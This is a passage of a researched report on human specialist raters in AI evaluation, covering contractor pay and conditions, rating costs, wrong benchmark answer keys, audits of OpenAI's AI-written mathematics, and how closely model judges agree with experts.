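In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off at least 500 people from the team that labelled and rated data for its Grok chatbot, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which relayed a Business Insider report. xAI told staff by email that it no longer needed most "generalist AI tutor positions". It also promised to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The dismissed workers lost access to xAI's systems at once, but the company said it would pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November.

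Nine months later, xAI stopped recruiting specialists, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). The company had spent months looking for accountants, scientists and comedians. This may be weak evidence about other developers, which mostly hire raters through outside firms instead of employing them directly.

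Those firms have grown quickly. Mercor took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, put its network at over 100,000 in 2026, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has passed $1 billion in revenue and has hundreds of thousands of gig workers. Outlier claims more than 700,000 graduates. Specialists now make up 30% of Prolific's participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

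Companies report their own network sizes, which can include people who signed up but never received any work. The amount they pay out is a better guide. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star in August, reported that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That comes to about $133 each, or a little over an hour's work at the average rate on Mercor's site, so for the typical contractor this is a side job.

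### What the work pays

Published rates vary widely even within one profession. The table compares Mercor's advertised ranges, as Dagens PS reported them in September 2026, with the lowest and highest platform medians on 4 December 2026. The medians come from *The AI Training Rate Card*, a comparison of advertised pay by the job board AITraining.jobs.

| Field | Mercor's adverts, per hour | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
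|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $110–250 | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $60–150 | $20 | $141 |
| Finance | $60–180 | $18 | $180 |
| Software | – | $30 | $110 |

Some of the spread in pay arises because the platforms recruit in different countries. But among roles open only to US residents, Surge's median for law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour, while another firm, Volga Partners, had a median of $24. In October 2026, PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that recruiters were offering a civil rights lawyer up to $400 an hour and an expert in condensed matter physics $170.

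These are advertised rates, and earnings can be much lower. Mercor's site gives its average as $111 an hour, while Foody has said about $125. Mercor's summary of salary data puts the average for AI trainers in general at $31, with $12 to $25 for simple tasks. Contractors are also paid only for the hours they can bill.

Some contractors are pleased with the arrangement. Kozak earns as much in 20 hours for Mercor as in 40 hours of social work. A physician quoted by Dagens PS said the hourly pay matched a doctor's salary. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who uses the work to fill slow months, told the Wall Street Journal that it was rewarding and had taught her about AI's limitations. Another doctor works 50 to 60 hours a week in a hospital and about ten more for Mercor on her days off. Her clinical knowledge is current, but an evaluator might reasonably ask how alert she is during those ten hours.

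### Time limits and lost pay

Other contractors describe work that can stop without warning. A 2026 joint investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine followed a former journalist it calls Katya. She passed Mercor's AI interview and a background check, installed monitoring software, and joined hundreds of people writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Two days later the project paused, and within days a supervisor announced that it was over. Katya had been counting on the money for the deposit on a flat.

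A communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria worked on a leading laboratory's project through an unnamed broker. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The workforce tripled, tasks disappeared within seconds, and her hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. Team leaders seldom answered questions about changing rubrics, and some had "No DMs!" on their profiles.

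This is only Victoria's account, and Bianet includes no reply from the client. If it is accurate, the rule also affected the quality of the ratings. A rater paid $125 an hour who has one file left to read at the 29th minute of a half-hour task must choose between opening it and collecting $62.50. An evaluator who wants careful work could pay for the time a task takes and examine unusually slow raters separately.

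Foody says demand from AI laboratories is three to four times what Mercor can supply. That is hard to reconcile with Victoria's empty queue and an acceptance rate of 1% to 2%. Both can be true if the shortage is in a few fields, such as medicine, while generalist writers compete for the remaining work.

Disputes over pay have reached the courts. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassifying contractors and not paying them for waiting time. The company denies wrongdoing, and a court has given the settlement preliminary approval, according to Cook in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*. Surge faces class-action claims of wage theft and misclassification, and another suit alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 professionals as independent contractors. Outlier's terms allow it to withhold "some or all amounts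 accrued" when it decides a worker has broken the rules.

Individual complaints are harder to assess because outsiders can't tell who is right. Dagens PS repeats one from the review site Trustpilot, in which a worker denied an accusation of cheating and said the company had closed the account without paying $3,000 it owed. The risk for evaluators is that good specialists with other income will leave first, and those who stay will be least able to object to a bad rubric or an impossible deadline.

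### What 500 trajectories cost

Having three specialists judge each of 500 agent trajectories would take 750 hours and cost $93,750. This assumes half an hour per rating, in line with Pisupati and colleagues' study, and Foody's average of $125 an hour.

500 × 3 × 0.5 hours × $125 = $93,750

For comparison, the same 500 items could be judged by preference vote, again with three raters each. We assume that a vote takes two minutes and that raters earn $20 an hour, which is within the range for simple tasks.

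500 × 3 × (2/60) hours × $20 = $1,000

The trajectories cost about 94 times as much. They take 15 times as long to rate, and specialists earn about 6 times as much per hour, so the length of the job adds more to the cost than the specialist's wage does. Paying a specialist $125 an hour for two-minute votes would cost only $6,250, but the specialist would have no time to open a file.

The estimate is sensitive to both time and pay. The half hour covers only checking flagged errors. At two hours, the figure for judging coding work from scratch, the bill would be $375,000. At half an hour each, median pay for American law, medicine and finance roles would put the bill between $18,000 and $225,000, depending on the platform.

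The evaluator also pays the broker. Bianet puts Mercor's gross revenue at roughly $2 billion a year as of June 2026, and its payments to contractors, at $4 million a day, come to about $1.46 billion a year. If the two figures are comparable, contractors receive about 73 cents of each dollar clients pay, and $93,750 in wages would cost the client around $128,000.

Calling in the third specialist only to settle disagreements would cut wages to about $69,500, if specialists disagreed as often as the HealthBench physicians did. If the aim is only to learn how closely a model judge agrees with specialists, the evaluator can also save money by choosing the items more carefully. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) first has several models score every item, which costs little. It then draws 20 random sets of items and sends people the set on which the judge's agreement with the other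 models is closest to its agreement with them overall. In the paper's tests, this method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random choice for the same accuracy, and it saved $1,041.67 on one medical dataset. It works only to the extent that the judge's agreement with other models reflects its agreement with people. The savings are largest in fields such as oncology, where the paper cites rates of up to $500 an hour.

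### When the developer pays the rater

A developer's incentives depend on how it will use the ratings. Mistakes in training data make its model worse, so it has good reason to want strict and accurate ratings for training. When it plans to publish a score, generous ratings benefit it more. Raters who hope for another contract may sense which ratings the client prefers, and a client can drop a strict rater without giving a reason.

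Hiding which model wrote an answer removes much of this pressure, unless the grader guesses correctly, as some did in GDPval. A grader who fears for the profession might favour the human's work, and one who earns extra money from AI companies might favour the AI's. OpenAI also ran GDPval on both its own models and its competitors'.

Like Surge, the broker Mercor both supplies specialists and publishes a test, APEX-Agents. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. A harder test can help a broker sell developers the data they need to pass it.

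Confidentiality makes all this difficult to examine. Katya's managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and she never learned whose model she was training or why. Secrecy helps keep test items out of training data, and a rater who doesn't know the client can't favour it. But it also prevents raters from declaring conflicts of interest, such as working for a law firm that is suing the client. Victoria asked Bianet to withhold her name because of the confidentiality clauses in her contract. Because of such clauses, an outsider who doubts a published score may be unable to ask the raters how long they had or what they were told.

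The contracts and monitoring have also drawn complaints. The academic Laura Kittel read Mercor's contract as giving the company's clients free rights to her existing and future papers, and when she tried to change it, an AI assistant told her she could not. Mercor says the terms cover only work that a contractor chooses to use in a project. After a data breach in 2026 exposed interview recordings and screenshots, contractors filed at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The suits also allege that Mercor monitored its contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor said it strongly disputes the claims and complies with all relevant laws.

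An evaluator can keep the test items private and still publish the screening test and its pass rate, the instructions, the pay, the time per item, the source of funding and each rater's verdicts, with code numbers in place of names. Outsiders have made good use of such material. Borgohain and Mariathas needed the physicians' individual verdicts to analyse HealthBench, and Chandna and colleagues needed the original code to criticise the work of Wen and colleagues.

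## What happens when the answer key is wrong or the model outruns the rater?

Test items, rubrics and automatic checks depend on someone having found the right answer first. If that answer is wrong, grading penalizes models that solve the question and rewards those that repeat the mistake. These errors are most likely to go unnoticed in specialist fields, because few people know enough to spot them. Models can also produce new results, which have no answer key, faster than those few people can read them.

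### How evaluators make answer keys

For a hard test, specialists usually write questions at the edge of their fields and work out the answers themselves. A second specialist can review them, but a reviewer who only reads the solution may repeat its author's mistake, and one who solves the question from scratch may need as long as the author did.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems for *TheoPhysEval* from physicists, who mostly adapted calculations from their own recent papers. For one problem, about black holes, a co-author of the paper it came from needed about a day to redo the calculation. The researchers estimate that only a few other experts could have solved it without AI, and that they would have needed several days. They doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50. Checking every answer key independently would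 therefore take many specialists, each with a day or more to spare.

A program can calculate answer keys in bulk, but a single mistake in the program affects many of them. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a test of tax calculations whose instructions said that one line of the form could not fall below zero. The program that produced the final answers left this rule out. Adding it changed 27 of the 300 keys, or 9%.

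Evaluators can also copy errors from a published source. For one problem in *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), the answer key came from a paper that gave the wrong speed. Twelve models found the correct value, about 1.246 metres per second, and scored about 50%, while the two that matched the paper's mistake scored 100%.

### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose that a share w of a test's keys are wrong. A model gets a share a of the other questions right, and happens to match a share m of the wrong keys. Its score is then

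score = a(1 − w) + mw

If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model that never matches a wrong key scores 90%. Differences near that ceiling mean little. A model that misses 1% of the questions with correct keys scores 89.1%, and one that misses 3% scores 87.3%, only slightly lower for three times as many mistakes. Matching wrong keys can even reverse the ranking. A model that misses 3% of the questions with correct keys but matches 30% of the wrong keys scores 90.3%, higher than the perfect model.

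Some leaderboards are already this close. On *Physics* (2025), a test of university-level problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4%, GPT-6 Sol 90.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 89.9%. Those scores correspond to 544, 542 and 541 answers marked correct out of 602. If the answer key were wrong on two questions where Astra matched it and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right answer, correcting the key would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Astra.

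### Humanity's Last Exam, subject by subject

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers work for the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes some of the models they tested. Outside specialists judged each question, its reference answer and its worked solution separately. Several models also attempted the questions repeatedly, to show where their answers differed from the key, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. When a question looked repairable, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections, and an in-house expert settled on one version.

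Only 668 questions (27%) passed unchanged. The team corrected 1,143 and listed the other 689 as uncertain. The table covers the corrected and uncertain questions.

| Subject | Question is sound | Reference answer is sound | Worked solution is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Over 92% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
| Biology and medicine | Over 92% | 58.6% | 66.4% |
| Chemistry | 73.3% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
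| Physics | 30.0% | Under 30% | 10.9% |
| Engineering, humanities and others | 22–27% | Under 30% | Almost none |

In mathematics, biology and medicine, the questions were nearly always clear, but reviewers judged more than a third of the reference answers wrong. In physics and engineering, they labelled about two-thirds or more of the questions and answers "uncertain". The low figures for these two subjects may therefore reflect the limits of the reviewers as much as the quality of the questions.

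The corrections raised the scores of seven models by about 8 to 12 points. GPT-5.2 went from 33.4% to 43.3% overall, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the items where the team had changed the question or the key. The ratio of these gains suggests that about a quarter of the questions contained a fault that affected scores. The models' ranking stayed the same, though Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from seven points to five.

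### Six physics tests, before and after correction

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, tried to avoid the problem of undecided reviewers by matching questions to physicists who knew the subfield. They published their audit of six physics tests in September 2026, and sorted each failure into one of three kinds:

- a model error, where the question and key are sound but the model's answer is wrong
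- a grader error, where the scoring software rejects a correct answer
- a benchmark error, where the question or the key is defective

The reviewers attributed 194 of the 308 errors (63%) to the benchmarks, 95 (31%) to the scoring software and 19 (6%) to the model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of these faults could be found without a specialist. One question from Humanity's Last Exam asked for a ratio of two quantities, each of the form 1 − cos θ, and the key gave −√2. Since 1 − cos θ is never negative, the ratio can't be either. The question writer had the right algebra but made a mistake in the last line, and the answer is 2 − √2. Another test asked how long an electron took to reach a detector without giving a distance or a speed. In a third, the software gave the model no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number.

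Reviewers needed training to notice other faults. The answer to one question was the lowest energy of a magnetic model, but the question did not specify which of two common conventions to use for the spins. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four. A reviewer who knew only one convention would have calculated an answer and found nothing wrong.

The table shows average scores over several attempts, before and after the reviewers repaired or removed defective questions and replaced the scoring software.

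| Test | Questions kept | GPT-5.6 Sol before | GPT-5.6 Sol after | Claude Fable 5 before | Claude Fable 5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 87 of 100 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 7.5% | 84.8% |
| UGPhysics | 82 of 100 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 78.3% | 87.8% |
| HLE-Physics (from Humanity's Last Exam) | 116 of 202 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 47.0% | 75.7% |
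| CMT-Benchmark | 49 of 50 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 53.5% | 85.2% |
| CritPt | 54 of 70 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 28.6% | 78.2% |

The corrected scores leave little room to tell strong models apart, except on HLE-Physics. The original scores, by contrast, suggested that the best models failed most advanced physics questions.

The rise in CritPt scores is hard to interpret because the official answers are secret. The "before" scores come from an outside testing firm, while the reviewers derived their own keys for the "after" scores. Before the reviewers repaired any wording, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% with those keys on the 56 questions they examined, so most of the jump came from the change of keys and scoring method. A single reviewer handled each question and could use AI tools, so some of the new keys may contain mistakes that a model would share. Ansari and colleagues reduced this risk by asking reviewers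 to outline their own approach before reading a reference solution. They also cite a separate correction by Anthropic, in which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4%, though Anthropic has an interest in finding faults in a test that its models fail.

Even specialists often disagreed about what was at fault when an answer failed. Doctoral students in physics reviewed the rejected answers from the first four tests in the table, with an AI-written preliminary review to refer to. Two students gave the same label to 140 of the 196 answers that both reviewed, or 71%, and a third student settled the other 56. If the two students used the three labels in about the same proportions as the final results, chance agreement would be about 47% and kappa about 0.46.

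Most of these disputes were over whether to blame the test or the software, which doesn't affect the model's corrected score. But in 13 cases from HLE-Physics, one student blamed the question and the other blamed the model. The final count for that test was eight model errors out of 98 failures. If all 13 disputed cases had counted as model errors, the total could have been as high as 21, and the corrected score would have been lower.

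### Using the model to find doubtful keys

The better the model, the more likely it is that the key is wrong when the two disagree. Suppose again that 10% of keys are wrong and the model never matches a wrong key. If it gets half of the other questions right, it fails 55% of the test, and wrong keys account for 18% of those failures. If it gets 99% of them right, it fails 10.9%, and wrong keys account for 92% of the failures. An evaluator with a few days of specialist time should therefore spend it on the questions that the strongest models fail.

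A model's confidence can help to distinguish its own errors from errors in the answer key. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right, fell from 63 to 28 once the keys changed. The model had confidently given many correct answers that were marked wrong under the old keys.

TheoPhysEval used this kind of signal. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, for under $3 per problem on average. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, until Chandra and colleagues found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. With only 50 problems, each uncorrected mistake would have lowered the score by two percentage points. An automated analysis of the answers also found two questions that didn't specify a convention, so the researchers changed the key to accept the conventions the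 agents had used.

Disagreement is an especially good signal in that test because the answers are long decimals or sequences of numbers, so an agent will almost never match a wrong key by luck. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a guess matches a wrong key a fifth of the time, and the error then goes unnoticed.

Re-examining only a model's failures biases the results in its favor. Suppose a test has 200 questions, 20 of them with wrong keys, and two equally good models each solve 144 of the 180 sound questions. Model A also matches five of the wrong keys, while Model B matches none. Specialists check only A's 51 failures and remove the 15 questions with wrong keys. Of the 185 that remain, A scores 149, or 80.5%, and B scores 144, or 77.8%. If the specialists had checked all 200, they would have removed 20 questions, and both models would have scored 80%.

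The physics audit worked this way for four of its six tests. In HLE-Physics, the reviewers saw only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt of an earlier run, and they removed 86. The model had already matched the key at least once on 104 of the 116 questions that remained, so its corrected score was almost certain to be high. Before the correction, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both scored 47%. Afterwards GPT-5.6 Sol led by three points, much like A and B in the example. In CMT-Benchmark, the reviewers checked all 50 questions, whatever the model had answered, and found faults in 30. There, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead shrank from 7.5 points to two. The selection may not explain the whole difference, but the two fully reviewed tests are better evidence that models are close to the ceiling.

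Mistaken verdicts also raise the model's score, because reviewers who wrongly call a question defective can only remove one that the model missed. Yeadon and colleagues judged the key wrong or defective in 16 of 99 questions from the same exam. The audit's much higher rate, 86 of 202, may come partly from a broader definition of a defect and partly from mistaken verdicts.

One remedy that takes little extra work is to have specialists also check a random sample of the questions that the model passed. If they checked 50 and found no wrong key, the evaluator could be fairly confident that fewer than about 6% of the rest had wrong keys. Hiding which answer is the key and which is the model's would also help, since a reviewer who knows that a famous model disagrees with the key may look harder for a fault in the question.

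### 722 papers in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open mathematical problems it had given to an unreleased model. According to Leech and colleagues, the company claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro.

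The Hindustan Times (2026) counted 127 solved problems with machine-checkable proofs. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues put the figure at 42%, or about 156. OpenAI had promised to keep adding such proofs, which may explain the difference. Many of the manuscripts are over 100 pages long.

If 722 manuscripts were refereed like First Proof's June batch, with two or three referees per solution and at most four solutions per referee, they would need 1,444 to 2,166 reports from about 360 to 540 referees, even if none ran past 12 pages. The shortage of readers predates AI. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of a conjecture about packing spheres, which combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations, and could not certify it as a whole.

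The first errors surfaced within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting some statements, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

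One error invalidated three papers because results in the release depend on each other. Leech and colleagues note that the 62-page solution to a famous problem about equations in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three independently has a 95% chance of being sound, the solution has about an 86% chance of being sound. A referee who finds no mistake in the 62 pages has checked only one of the three results.

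Specialists could cover only a small part of the material. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and only one had a machine-checked proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. As a journal editor, he said, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

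It is hard to say how many errors remain. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. The newsletter thezvi (2026) argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few had. That argument is reasonable for the famous problems, which attract readers, but much weaker for an obscure result whose paper perhaps nobody has finished reading. The three withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, but that figure reflects only errors that someone found.

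A random sample would give a better estimate. If specialists read 50 manuscripts drawn at random from those without a machine-checked proof and found serious errors in five, the true rate would probably lie between 3% and 22%. That range is wide, but it would not depend on which problems happened to be popular. OpenAI also has not said which of the roughly 3,600 other problems its model failed to solve. Sutherland wants it to publish that list so that others can judge how often the model succeeds.

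A proof can be correct for a long time before anyone understands it. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow took 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalise and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that two weeks after the 166-page proof was released, mathematicians believed it but had learned very little from it. A specialist may also use a result without understanding it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that an OpenAI proof from October had removed technical obstacles from his work, but that he did not know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report from late November.

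### What the audit of ten earlier proofs established

A smaller release gave specialists more time for each proof. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in fields from geometry to quantum computing. An internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model translated each one into Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000.

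Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of individual chapters, as they stood on 27 August. They found no confirmed serious error in any main result. They did not reconstruct the proofs, and the assessments vary in depth. One assessment confirmed a key constant by independent calculation but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. Three of the ten chapters had only one assessment each.

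The eighth chapter, on a geometric inequality, is the weakest. One of its two reviewers asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check. Neither found an error, but Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified instead of averaging the two opinions.

The reviewers withdrew an objection to the sixth chapter because it rested on a misread formula. The chapter uses the probability that an event does not happen, written with a bar over the event's symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula seemed to refer to the probability that the event does happen. The objection was plausible for the altered formula but irrelevant to the real one. Raters who receive a document through such software, or ask a model to read it for them, can make the same mistake, but they can catch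 it in seconds by checking the typeset page.

The person best placed to check that chapter may be Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of the theorem in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he wrote that he presumed the proof was correct, since there was supposedly a Lean version, but that he would need some time to digest it. He was relying on the software, as the public probably would.

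Later research added a different kind of support. Another mathematician gave a proof of a stronger version of the seventh chapter's result, and if that proof is valid, OpenAI's result follows from it. An independent paper also disproved the fourth chapter's conjecture, but with a single pair of examples, whereas OpenAI claims infinitely many. Some of these follow-up papers also used AI, so they are independent of OpenAI but not of AI models.

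The audit also treated correctness and credit as separate questions. Reviewers of the fifth chapter thought its mathematics very probably right but wanted a clearer account of which methods were already known. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports stronger complaints from other experts, who say earlier ideas were used without proper citation. A computer check of the proof can't settle such complaints, which only a reader who knows the older literature can judge.

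Such a check also does not show that a theorem amounts to what its announcement says. In October, OpenAI said it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, and described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private at first, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and later released its Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, does not dispute the code. It objects that the problem's official description explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved, unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. To see this, a rater has to know what the prize problem requires and recognise that the code proves a different theorem.

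## How much of the specialist's work can software do?

Refereeing OpenAI's October manuscripts in the usual way would have taken up the time of several hundred mathematicians. Software can do part of this kind of work in three ways. A model can give the verdict, a program can check an argument mechanically, or a model can do some of the searching and leave the decision to a person.

### How often do model judges agree with specialists?

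An early test, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compare 25 pairs of answers to questions in their field, on subjects such as food allergies and depression. GPT-4o wrote one answer in each pair and the older GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the other. GPT-4, as the judge, agreed with the dietitians about the better answer 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time. Chance would give about 50%, so the kappas are roughly 0.36 and 0.28. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and much of the evidence from 2026 concerns mathematical proofs.

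In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 people with doctoral-level training graded more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university mathematics problems. This took over 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes a proof. Seven models graded the same proofs, and several were too generous. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5's average marks were up to 0.18 higher than the experts', and Llama 4 Maverick's were up to 0.36 higher. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Llama therefore failed fewer than 10% of the proofs and the experts failed 32%, so even if all its rejections were right, it caught at most about 30% of the proofs the experts failed.

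Other judges did better, but their scores depended heavily on how their instructions were worded. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing, ranged from 76.6% for a small open model to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt requiring strict step-by-step checking cut the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by more than a quarter, because the model began to reject sound proofs.

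Naik and colleagues also looked at how judges pass bad proofs. Sometimes the judge repeated the flawed step word for word and accepted it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument itself and then passed the repaired proof. The researchers turned the second error into a test by telling the judge to repair the proof and then fail it if the repair was more than trivial. Their final method combined 12 judgements from eight different prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight of the 12 passed it. This raised the balanced accuracy of the small models by up to about nine points, and some of them then matched the large ones.

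Giving partial credit is harder than grading pass or fail. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, each meant to lose a set number of the seven marks, in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the 48 altered solutions with a weighted kappa of 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, none exceeded 0.53, because the model has to solve the problem before it can grade the attempt. The solutions cover only six problems, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance.

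The most favourable result comes from an August study of cheap judges. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three open models 1,000 olympiad-level proofs, each with a reference solution, and passed a proof only if all three models did. The verdict matched the human grader's on 879 proofs, with a kappa of 0.73. Failing every proof would have matched on 659. On a sample of 200 proofs, the two best cheap models did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7. The cheapest model cost $0.0016 per proof, compared with $0.16 for Opus. But even when all three models had to agree, the human grader had failed about one in seven of the proofs they passed.

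### Why a perfect judge would still disagree

Specialists make mistakes, so a judge that never erred would sometimes contradict them. Suppose two specialists are each right on a pass-or-fail question with probability s, and their mistakes are independent. They agree with each other with probability

s² + (1 − s)²

Suppose two equally accurate specialists choose between two possible verdicts and err independently. If they agree 82% of the time, each is right 90% of the time, and no judge that errs independently of them can agree with either one more than 90% of the time. A judge that agrees with a specialist as often as another specialist does is about as accurate as one specialist. By this measure, OpenAI's GDPval grader was somewhat less accurate than a single expert, because its agreement with the experts was five points lower than their agreement with one another.

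If passes and fails are equally common and mistakes fall evenly on both, the highest kappa a software judge can reach against a specialist is the square root of the specialists' kappa with each other. In Nader, Aljabea and colleagues' *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory, pairs of human graders agreed on graduate-level proofs with kappas from 0.48 to 0.83, which give ceilings of about 0.69 to 0.91. A judge with a kappa of 0.65 would be close to the lowest ceiling but well short of the highest. The olympiad experts' kappa of 0.76 gives a ceiling of about 0.87, so the models below 0.70 had real room to improve.

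The human graders may therefore have been wrong on some of the 121 proofs where they and Grayzel's judges disagreed. Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 of them without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the judges on 18 and with the humans on 22. The sample had too many proofs that the judges had passed and the humans had failed, and weighting the two kinds of disagreement by how often they occurred raises the judges' share to about 48%. If GPT-5.5 was right every time, the judges' true accuracy was nearer 94% than 88%.

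That figure is open to doubt. GPT-5.5 is also a language model and may make the same mistakes as the judges. Many of the disputes were about convention, such as whether an olympiad solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. In 32 of the 45 cases where the judges were more lenient, the human had given four or five marks out of seven. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round a half-good proof up to a pass or down to 0 or 1.

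### Mistakes that judges share with the models they judge

The ceiling applies only if the judge's mistakes are independent of the specialist's. A judge that has learned the same mistake as the specialist can agree with the specialist more often than a perfect judge would. It is worse for a judge to share mistakes with the model it is judging, because it will then approve them. For example, a judge model that learned the old creatinine limit for metformin from outdated web pages will pass an answer that relies on that limit, and so may another company's model that was trained on the same pages.

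*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the effect by using one model's answers to mark other models' work. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it couldn't recognise right answers that it had missed. The underrating may be the bigger problem for an evaluator who wants to know whether a new model is the best yet. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT judge may give high marks to clinical text by a GPT model because neither can detect the error.

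Adding judges helps less than it seems to. If judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then n judges carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The average correlation among ten judges was 0.21, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), so the ten were worth about 3.5. At that correlation a hundred judges would be worth about 4.6. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found them worth only about two independent votes. The best single judge did as well as the whole panel or better.

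Changing the kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length. The errors were still correlated when each vendor's more expensive models were used. The authors could not tell whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the rubric or something else.

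Hossain and colleagues recommend having people label a small set of trusted examples and using it to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. In up to 28% of their comparisons, a test that ignored shared errors showed one system to be significantly better, but a test that allowed for them did not.

### What Lean certifies and what it leaves to a person

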